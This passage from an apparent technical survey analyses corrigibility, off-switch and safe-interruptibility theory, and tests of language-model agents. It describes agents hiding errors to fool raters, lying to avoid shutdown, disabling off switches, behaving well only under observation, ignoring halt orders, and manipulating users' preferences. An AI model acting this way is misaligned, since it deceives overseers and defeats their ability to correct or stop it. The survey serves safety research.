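The main example is an assistant that installs graphics software and can hide error messages. To see how the training goes wrong, suppose that installation succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 5, doing nothing is worth 0, and failure is worth −5 whether or not the assistant hides the error. The rater recognises a successful installation, but if she sees neither success nor an error, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. Her expected value in that case is therefore −1.

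| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show any error | −1 | −1 |
| Install and hide any error | −1 | 1.4 |

Training favours hiding errors, although the best policy is to leave the machine alone. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If she assumes that every quiet screen hides a failure, hiding errors no longer helps, but she also rates leaving the machine alone at −5. Training then favours attempting the installation, which she rates at −1, so the assistant does harm to avoid a worse rating.

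Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation when it makes the rater overestimate it more, and overjustification when it sacrifices true return to make a better impression. They prove that, when observations are a fixed function of the state, a policy that maximises apparent return but isn't truly optimal must do at least one of these. One of their examples of overjustification is an assistant that produces needlessly long logs.

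The errors would cancel out if the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but the paper calls this case unrealistic. A more practical remedy is for the learning algorithm to model what raters see and believe. If their beliefs are known, their choices determine the return up to a constant and a set of possibilities that the feedback can't distinguish, however well the algorithm models the raters. This set is sometimes empty, but in other cases it is large enough that the resulting policy could be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

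### Rewarding deference directly

An assistant that defers only when this serves the human will stop deferring when it knows better, or thinks it does. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. "Corrigible" here means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with the largest weight on the first:

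| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down |
| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, less if it changes |
| U₃, honesty | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if a set of other goals stays as achievable as before, less otherwise |
| U₅, the task | Between −B and B |

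In the File Deletion Game, B is 5, and the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions if the impact penalty is 0 or −1. The assistant gains 46 from the first term by waiting instead of acting, and loses at most 45 from the others (24 on honesty, 11 on impact and 10 on the task). Waiting is therefore better whatever the assistant has observed.

The proof of deference needs no assumption about what the human knows or how rational she is. Nayebi presents this as an advantage, because the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can't occur. The assistant in this version of the game can also send messages, so it could earn the full task payoff of 2 by waiting and truthfully reporting the type of code. If it couldn't communicate, always waiting would earn 1.

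The deference result follows almost immediately from the reward, because an optimal agent will wait if waiting brings more reward than it could gain in any other way. Unlike the original off-switch game, this theorem doesn't explain why deference would help the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, but an agent with Nayebi's weights would wait for her approval.

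The paper proves that deference and benefit are independent. For example, if the task is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, a perfectly deferential agent earns −2. To show that its agent is beneficial, the paper assumes that the human shuts the agent down whenever her information implies that the action is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. The first assumption restores much of what made the human useful in the original game, but it doesn't ensure that she has good information.

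Nayebi argues that other methods fail because they combine everything in one reward, and proves that no single reward satisfies all the requirements in every world of a certain class. But a weighted sum of five terms is also a single reward. The impossibility result applies to a class that includes worlds where the agent can rewrite its future rewards, whereas the deference theorem concerns a one-round game with no such action. Separate terms may make the design easier to inspect, but they don't explain why one theorem is negative and the other positive.

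The terms also have to be learned. For an imperfect agent, the one-round theorem bounds the chance of a violation by a constant times its planning error plus four times its reward error. The reward error is the largest error on any possible history, so a low average error in testing isn't enough. The honesty term is especially hard to learn because it depends on the true state, which raters may not see. If they judge honesty from partial information, the learned term could reward messages that merely look true. The paper describes the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning, but the results of Lang and colleagues suggest that collecting more ratings of the same kind might not fix it.

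### Many rounds

In the multi-round version, the agent's present choice also affects its later rewards. Suppose we replace one unapproved action with waiting. That round's reward rises by at least a margin Δ₁, which is 46 − 45 = 1 with the weights above. Later rounds may go worse, however, and the resulting loss can be as large as

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}$$

where γ is the discount factor and B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ bounds the reward in a round. The theorem requires this margin, and similar ones for honesty and low impact, to exceed ε₀. In the example B_max is 64, so γ has to be below 1/129.

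Other weights do only slightly better. The margin for low impact can't exceed α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. The condition therefore requires 1 > 8γ/(1 − γ), or γ below 1/9. In the proof, the limit is 1/3, and the suggested remedy for higher γ is to cap the rewards. But capping every round's reward also limits the margins. If no reward exceeds C in size, a margin can be at most 2C, while the possible later loss is 2Cγ/(1 − γ), so γ must still be below 1/2. The guarantee covers agents that give little weight to anything beyond the present round.

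This restriction reflects a real incentive to stay on, because an agent that has shut down presumably stops receiving the reward for waiting in each round. With the same weights and γ = 0.9, suppose that one lie would stop the human from ever shutting the agent down. The lie lowers the agent's reward by at most 45. Each later round is worth at least 13 more to the agent than being off, since the reward of 23 for waiting exceeds the largest possible difference on the task, which is 10. Over a long run this comes to at least 117, so the agent does better by lying.

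For an imperfect agent with a small enough discount factor, the bound on the chance of any violation in T rounds is

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,C_\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

The first factor combines the errors in planning and the learned reward, and C_Δ depends on the margins. The final sum grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.05 and T = 10 it is about 5 × 10¹¹, so even tiny errors make the bound exceed 1. A mistake in round ten has almost no effect on the discounted total, so a nearly optimal total is weak evidence of how the agent behaves by then. If planning and learning were both exact, the bound would be zero for any finite number of rounds.

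The other multi-round guarantees are weaker. Nayebi represents the gradual erosion of oversight with a meter between 0 and 1. Provided no violation occurs, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Over ten rounds this bound is at least 0.95 for every possible level, so it rules out very little. The guarantee of net benefit requires an expected task payoff of at least B in every round. Since B is also the maximum payoff, every round must reach the maximum, and even then the formula allows no error.

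### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker might replace the five terms with something else, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions. For any computer program, Nayebi constructs an agent that runs the program and then misbehaves if it finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could therefore tell whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

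This rules out a universal checker, but engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. The argument also applies only to agents with unlimited memory and time. If an agent and its environment have finitely many states, a checker could in principle examine every state they can reach, though there may be far too many to examine in practice.

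The paper then limits the question to a fixed number of steps H. It states that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, and that an auditor can verify this without seeing private details such as the model's weights. The claim seems too strong as stated. An agent could assign random values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution. An efficient test for this would give an efficient randomised method for every NP-complete problem, which probably doesn't exist.

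Sampling does work if any violation would have at least some minimum probability p per run. About 3/p independent runs without a violation are enough to rule out an unsafe agent with 95 per cent confidence. For p = 0.001, that is 3,000 runs, each from the same starting condition. Runs of H steps would not catch an agent that first misbehaves after step H, so for an agent with no end point, someone would have to repeat the check for as long as it runs.

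## Interruptibility when the environment changes

Orseau and Armstrong let an operator override the agent directly, whereas in the off-switch game the robot decides whether to defer. They ask what the agent learns from repeated overrides. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The owners would rather have the boxes brought in, but the robot's experience makes staying indoors look better. Similarly, a robot that could disable its stop button might learn that doing so increases its reward.

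### Overriding the policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, so that it does not look like part of the task. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", in place of its base policy π. After a history h, its actual behaviour is the mixture

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

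In the simplest case, I(h) is 1 if the operator has pressed the button and 0 if she hasn't. The agent's designers choose θ_t, the probability that a press takes effect at step t.

If the operator always pressed the button in some state and it always worked, the agent would never try anything else there, so it couldn't learn what its other actions were worth. For this reason θ starts below 1 and rises slowly. In an MDP, one suitable schedule depends on n, the number of visits to the state so far:

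$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here ε is the probability that the agent explores by picking a random action, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Even if the operator presses the button on every visit, the chance of a free random choice on the nth visit is cc′/n. These chances add up to infinity, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If θ were 1 − c′/n, the chances would shrink like 1/n^1.5 and have a finite sum, so the agent might try some actions only finitely many times.

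With c′ = 1, a press works with probability 0.5 on the fourth visit, 0.9 on the hundredth and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth, so an emergency stop would be least reliable early on. Another schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log t, depends on the time step and takes about 3 × 10^43 steps to reach 0.99. Designers could use a faster schedule if the operator pressed the button only occasionally, because the agent could explore on the other visits.

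A base policy is safely interruptible if, whatever the rule for interrupting and whatever the interruption policy, some schedule with θ approaching 1 gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]=0$$

The agent produced the history h_t while people were interrupting it. V^π is the value of following π from then on without further interruptions, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent must therefore come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between V* and V^π, averaged over time, go to zero.

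An agent that meets this definition has no reason to disable the button to avoid interruptions, but it may disable it for other reasons. For example, the optimal robot might cut the button's cable if it lay across the shortest route to the boxes. The definition is also poorly suited to planned interruptions. If the operator stops the agent at 2 a.m. every night, she will want it to save its work first, and Orseau and Armstrong say this may need a completely different solution.

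### What Q-learning and Sarsa learn

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After every step they move one entry part of the way towards a target, which is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\ \text{ for Q-learning},\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})\ \text{ for Sarsa}$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action in its table, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, even if the operator forced it.

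Suppose the best next action is worth 10, the forced one is worth 2, and the operator interrupts half the time. Ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, Q-learning's target is 10, while Sarsa's averages 6. If a detour that avoids the operator is worth 8, Sarsa learns to take it and Q-learning doesn't. If the operator presses the button on every visit, Sarsa's average falls towards 2 as θ, the probability that a press takes effect, approaches 1. A more reliable button therefore gives the Sarsa agent a stronger reason to avoid the operator.

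Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example with a discount factor γ of 0.5 to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. The agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by going to the second, where it loses one step's reward each time it is interrupted. Without interruptions, going to the second state is better, with a value of 2 compared with 1.8 for staying. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the value of going is at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account never goes there.

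Safe Sarsa makes a small repair by drawing the next action in its target from the base policy, even when the operator has forced a different one. Its target in the example is 10 once exploration has faded, and it converges to the same table as Q-learning.

### Where the proof needs a fixed environment

Orseau and Armstrong introduce these results by saying that the real problem is an agent that keeps adapting to a changing environment. Their proof nevertheless uses the fixed, finite MDP of the standard convergence result for Q-learning. The agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions. Rewards are bounded, and the step sizes α for each state and action satisfy

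$$\sum_t \alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2<\infty$$

When transitions and rewards are fixed, the learner can converge to a single table, Q*, that agrees with its own targets. On average, each update reduces the largest error in the table towards γ times its former size, but this helps only if Q* stays fixed. Unlimited revisits keep every entry being corrected. The first condition on the step sizes lets an estimate move any distance from its initial value, and the second makes the random fluctuations die out. A step size of 1/N, where N counts the updates to an entry, satisfies both conditions and makes the estimate an average of all the targets so far.

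An average of all past rewards responds slowly to change. If a command earns 10 for 1,000 steps and then 0 for 100, the estimate is 10,000/1,100, or about 9.1. An agent with an alternative worth 5 issues the useless command about 1,000 times before switching. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new reward, so the estimate falls below 5 after seven steps and is almost exactly 0 after 100.

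With a fixed step size, however, the estimate never settles. If the command earns 0 or 20 at random with equal probability, the estimate fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.7, but the agent needs 69 steps instead of seven to notice the earlier change. No fixed step size meets the second condition, so the convergence proof does not apply to any of them.

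A single lasting change to the environment doesn't refute the theorem, because Q-learning converges from any starting table and the agent eventually recovers. Repeated changes can prevent this recovery. If the command is worth 10 and 0 in alternate months, the agent's average for it approaches 5, and an agent with an alternative worth 6 ends up ignoring the command even in the months when it is the better choice.

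Drift in the environment doesn't give Q-learning a reason to avoid the button, because its update target leaves out the forced action either way. Drift does remove the guarantee that the agent becomes good at its task. The definition of safe interruptibility combines not avoiding the button with becoming good at the task, and only the latter depends on the fixed table Q*.

Interruptions can still make drift harder to detect. Suppose an engineer notices that the command has become useless and overrides nine out of ten attempts. The agent learns about the command only when she lets it through, so it needs about 10,000 attempts, instead of 1,000, before its average falls to 5. The schedules also make drift harder to detect. With c and c′ equal to 1, an agent that has visited a state 10,000 times, and whose operator presses the button there every time, makes a free random choice on only one visit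 in 10,000, so it is unlikely to discover soon that another action has improved.

### Ideal agents in general environments

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about ideal agents allows some kinds of change. The agent works through a fixed list of all deterministic computer programs that could be generating its observations. It follows the best policy for the first program that matches its history, and explores at random in bursts that become longer but rarer. With θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, average sense.

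The program may contain a calendar, so the theorem covers a server whose software changes on the first of every month. But the proof requires one true program that generates the whole future, including every change. As evidence rules programs out, the agent moves down the list but never past the true program, so it must eventually stop. Exploration then ensures that the program where it stops is good enough for choosing actions. The programs also have to be deterministic, so the result doesn't cover the server from the earlier sections, which degrades at random.

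The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. Each unexpected change can rule out the agent's current program, and the true program may be extremely far down the list of candidates. Orseau and Armstrong use the theorem to answer the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

### Changes that the interruptions cause

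Some changes to the environment, such as a software release, happen whether or not anyone interrupts the agent. Interrupting the agent can itself cause other changes, and these can undermine the result even if the environment is otherwise fixed.

Orseau and Armstrong note that the interruption rule can depend on the past without breaking the Markov assumption, because it affects the agent's policy and does not change the environment. An operator can therefore become more cautious after each mistake without causing difficulty, as long as she only overrides the agent's actions.

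In the server table from the first section, by contrast, the engineer's shutdown is one of the environment's transitions. If the agent leaves a degraded server alone once and then acts optimally, the risk of shutdown lowers the value of that choice from 78.3 to 63.4, with a discount factor of 0.9. Q-learning learns this penalty like any other, and the theorem doesn't protect the engineer from an agent that tries to avoid the penalty.

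The way engineers record an override can determine whether an agent learns from it as a change to its action or as a feature of the environment. In the off-switch test of Leike and colleagues, an agent in a corridor has a 50 per cent chance of having to stand still until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. A2C, an algorithm that learns from the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored it, but only after a code change made it learn from "up" when an interruption replaced "left" with "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have learned that moving left in the corridor often fails. An agent that issues a command and reads "permission denied" faces much the same problem if its training data records the refusal as a result of the command.

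Some interruptions have lasting effects. Suppose the engineer revokes a credential, and the agent can observe whether it still has that credential. If she revokes it only as part of an override, Q-learning attributes the loss to the forced action, but its update target uses the highest-valued next action, whichever action was forced. If she revokes it because the agent chose to do something, such as delete a file, Q-learning attributes the loss to the deletion. That may be what she wants, but it also gives the agent a reason to delete files when she isn't watching.

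### Several agents learning at once

When agents share an environment, interrupting one can change the environment of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a crash. Bob's car, which nobody ever interrupts, therefore learns to follow too closely, even though this slightly reduces its reward. Adam's car still obeys him, but he is now afraid to brake.

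The original definition is hard to apply here, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which compares single learning steps and doesn't mention an optimal policy. It requires, for some schedule with θ approaching 1, that the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, and that each agent's next table satisfy

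$$P\big(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t^{(1)},\ldots,Q_t^{(m)},s_t,a_t,\theta\big)=P\big(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t^{(1)},\ldots,Q_t^{(m)},s_t,a_t\big)$$

Given every agent's current table, the state and the action, what an agent learns does not depend on how often interruptions take effect.

Agents satisfy this if they see everyone's actions, store a value for each combination of actions, explore enough, and use a learning rule that is neutral in the paper's sense. This means that once the state, joint action and tables are known, neither the update nor the data in it depends on θ. Q-learning is neutral, but plain Sarsa isn't. The paper gives two exploration schedules. The one based on log t works, but the one based on the m-th root of the number of visits, for m agents, seems to reduce exploration too fast. With a single agent, it makes the chance of a free random choice on the n-th visit shrink like 1/n², which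 has a finite sum. Using the 2m-th root instead gives 1/n, which has an infinite sum.

The proof also assumes fixed transitions, but the equation about tables requires only that interruptions don't affect the next state and reward, given the state and joint action. This condition holds for a release on a set date but fails if an engineer tightens the rules after every interruption. The new definition therefore handles drift from outside causes better than the original, but it guarantees less. The agents may never converge, and if they could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still affect which one they reach.

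It doesn't completely solve Adam's problem either. If Bob's car records that Adam's car braked, the interruption doesn't distort its table. But Bob's car still has to choose its speed before it can observe whether Adam brakes. If it predicts this from experience, interruptions influence its behaviour again. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition would have to be extended to cover such predictions.

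Agents that see only their own actions fail the test even in a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose B prefers 1 but chooses at random a fifth of the time, so it picks 0 one time in ten. If B's operator forces it to choose 1 on nine steps out of ten, it picks 0 one time in a hundred. A's expected reward for choosing 0 then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and A can't tell why because it doesn't see B's choices.

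El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by telling every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and discarding those steps from the data. This works in their model because the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome and doesn't depend on it. If interruptions do depend on the outcome, discarding steps can mislead the agent. Suppose an action leads to 10 or 0 with equal chances, and a supervisor marks half of the 0s as interrupted. The remaining outcomes average about 6.7, although the action is worth 5.

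### Which algorithms ignore modified actions

An override is one of many ways an agent's behaviour can differ from its policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model these cases with a modified-action MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects a network before letting it act.

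"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" proves that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified MDP, however actions are modified, if it keeps visiting every state and action. Virtual Sarsa, which like Safe Sarsa takes its next action from the agent's own policy, also converges to it if, in addition, its policy becomes greedy in the limit. Plain Sarsa, called Empirical Sarsa in the paper, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one, and may have no policy to converge to. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, take account of all modifications.

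These results correct an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had linked indifference to interruption with off-policy learning, where an algorithm learns about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications. Whether an algorithm ignores them depends on which equation it solves in the limit.

One experiment shows how much this choice matters. An agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

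| Algorithm | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. An honest agent that chose reality would earn 1.8, and evolution strategies found a policy that earns more by behaving well only under observation. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa because these agents reveal the flaw in the reward. That seems right as long as the supervisor catches every attempt, but an agent that ignores her also keeps trying, so it will succeed the first time she misses one.

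Indifference to modification is also a drawback when the modification damages the agent. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the interruption as a modified action, but they have to know in advance which changes to treat in which way.

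In these off-switch runs, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch late in training, and individual runs alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate was probably responsible. If so, the fixed rate, which lets an agent track a changing environment, also made Virtual Sarsa's indifference to the switch less stable.

### Tests of language-model agents

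A deployed language model doesn't normally update its weights after each command, so recent tests mostly measure whether it responds properly to an interruption during a task. Safe interruptibility is a different property, which concerns what an agent learns from many interruptions.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave models a harmless server health check and sent a message to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. When the message appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the message in the output. The OpenAI models complied much more often when they had not yet started the task. In a separate test with a login notice that prohibited automated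 access, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20.

The samples are small and most of the models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. A model may also have good reason to distrust instructions in a command's output, since an attacker could have put them there. Such distrust can't explain the trials in which the models acknowledged a halt instruction given in the conversation and carried on.

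Munirathinam also tested a program that watches the output and ends the agent's run as soon as the halt message appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. The perfect score follows from the program's design, according to the paper. Of these tests, this one is closest to Orseau and Armstrong's idea of an interruption, because the program takes over without needing the agent's agreement. Unlike their schedule, it works from the first visit.

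Two other tests change the task while the model is working. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) cuts reasoning short or supplies new information partway through, using five model families and four tasks. Models that did well on a fixed problem did not reliably do well under these conditions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) has users add to, revise or withdraw a request while an agent navigates websites, by default 60 per cent of the way through the run. Neither the agent nor the website resets. Both papers test whether a model can adapt, but an agent could adapt well and still ignore an order to stop.

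None of these experiments trained a model under repeated interruptions, so the question behind the theorems remains open for language models. There is some reason for concern, because developers often train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to high reward. Leike and colleagues say that these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether all policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. If training rewards finished tasks, a stopped run earns little, and an agent that can prevent the stop earns more. Developers could leave stopped runs out of the training data, but people tend to stop runs that are going badly, so the remaining runs would make risky behaviour look better than it is.

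## Assistance and oversight when people change

Orseau and Armstrong's results still hold if an operator becomes more cautious over time, because they concern what the agent learns and do not depend on what the operator wants. Assistance games do depend on what the human wants, and they fix it at the start. In the partially observable games of Emmons and colleagues, a single draw from P₀(s₀, θ) sets the first state of the world and θ, the parameters of the human's reward function. After that, the transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) changes the state of the world but never θ. Many analyses also fix how the human acts on θ, for example by assuming that she makes random errors at a constant rate. When both are fixed, an answer she gave last year is as good evidence of her current wishes as one she gave this morning.

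### When old answers stop being evidence

Suppose the maintenance agent keeps asking to restart a service during working hours. Each restart is worth 1 or −1 to the engineer, and she approves those worth 1. The agent starts with a uniform prior over p, the chance that a restart is worth 1. After 50 approvals in a row, it puts the chance of another approval at 51/52, or about 0.98. With these payoffs, the gain from deferring equals the chance that she would refuse, about 0.02.

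Now suppose the agent allows a 0.1 chance that her preferences have reversed since the last approval, so that p has become 1 − p. The gain from deferring is then

$$0.9\times\frac{1}{52}+0.1\times\frac{51}{52}\approx 0.12$$

This is six times as large, and further approvals would barely reduce it. After n approvals, the gain from asking is 1/(n + 2) if preferences are fixed, but 0.1 + 0.8/(n + 2) if they may have reversed. If each request takes attention worth 0.05 to the engineer, an agent that assumes fixed preferences stops asking after 19 approvals, while the other agent never stops. Once the first agent stops asking, it also loses its best evidence that she has changed, unless it can see how she reacts to the restarts.

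A steady risk of change gives the agent a schedule for asking. Suppose the engineer either wants all the restarts or wants none, and switches with probability h between one request and the next. The chance that her preference differs from her last answer, k requests later, is

$$\frac{1-(1-2h)^k}{2}$$

With h = 0.01 and the same cost of 0.05, asking first becomes worthwhile at k = 6. An agent that also counted the answer's value for later requests might ask sooner. Both agents need a rough estimate of h, but an agent that seldom asks learns little about h.

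The engineer's behaviour can change even if her preferences don't. Fifty approvals might mean that she likes the restarts, or that she has stopped reading the requests. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to her approving everything unread. Given the uniform prior, an engineer who reads the requests would approve 50 in a row with probability 1/51, while one who doesn't read them would certainly do so. Bayes' rule raises the probability that she isn't reading to 0.85. The probability that the next restart is worth 1 is then only 0.57, and deferring gains just 0.003, because she would probably approve a bad restart too. An agent that allowed only for changes in preference would keep sending her requests. The agent would learn more from one test request that a careful reader would refuse.

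### Preferences that the agent can influence

If the engineer's preferences drift independently of the agent's actions, a designer can make θ part of the hidden state and give it transition probabilities. The agent then tracks her preferences much as it tracked the server through the latency monitor. This is largely an estimation problem, like drift in the software. But if the agent's actions affect θ, the agent may be able to get more reward by changing what she wants.

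Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model changes in people with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which θ is a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can have different rewards under different θ. Adding θ to the state restores the Markov property but doesn't settle which reward function should count. If no policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach, they call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

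Such ambiguity can arise even if the agent has no influence. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted on both occasions, it wouldn't know which request to obey.

The choice is more dangerous when the system can influence people's preferences. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a believer who rates seeing more at 100. He returns to his original views if the system does nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for H steps then gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive whenever H is more than 2.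 According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks implicitly have this kind of objective.

They compare eight objectives and find an example where each goes wrong:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
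| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on improving people's values beyond their natural course, and may still harm them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the course of θ as it would have been | Often permits only inaction |
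| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Favours clickbait and rules out useful long plans |
| Privileged reward | Those of one θ that the designers choose | Requires a contested choice, and may drive the person away from that θ |
| ParetoUD | Those of every θ the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward isn't safe, even though the system can't gain by changing how the person will rate things later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry. He then hates the life and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. The assistant changes Derek's preferences as a by-product of giving him what he first wanted. Natural shifts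 and privileged reward can fail in the same way.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues study real-time reward in finite, deterministic worlds where the agent can permanently switch the person from one of two reward functions to the other. They prove that if the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough planning period. This is because the agent loses reward only while causing the switch and benefits at every later step. A shorter period can remove this incentive, but it also makes the agent ignore delayed harm. For example, a recommender that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

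The final objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. It requires that, for every reachable θ,

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ, π is the system's policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for one θ without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person endorses. Suppose a language lesson is worth 1 to a beginner and 5 to the fluent speaker she could become. A tutor may then teach her. But if she could also reach a state in which she is sick of the language and rates every lesson at −1, the tutor may not teach her at all, however unlikely that state is. A system that can influence people in more ways makes more states reachable, so more of them can veto its actions. Some of those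 vetoes may come from states that only manipulation would produce.

Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe either. If Bob the believer were instead someone who had learned to enjoy exercise, the same system might look like a good personal trainer. People often judge influence by how it happens, and may accept an argument but resent flattery that leads them to the same opinion. In this model, R_θ can't assign a value to the change from one θ to another, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so some of the difficulty may come from the model. The examples show that these eight objectives can fail, but they don't prove that every objective must.

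### Ignoring rewards that come from influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove an agent's reason to influence people without deciding what those people should want. Designers mark part of the state as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then maximises only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate state Z. To evaluate an action a, the designers calculate

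$$\mathcal{U}(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

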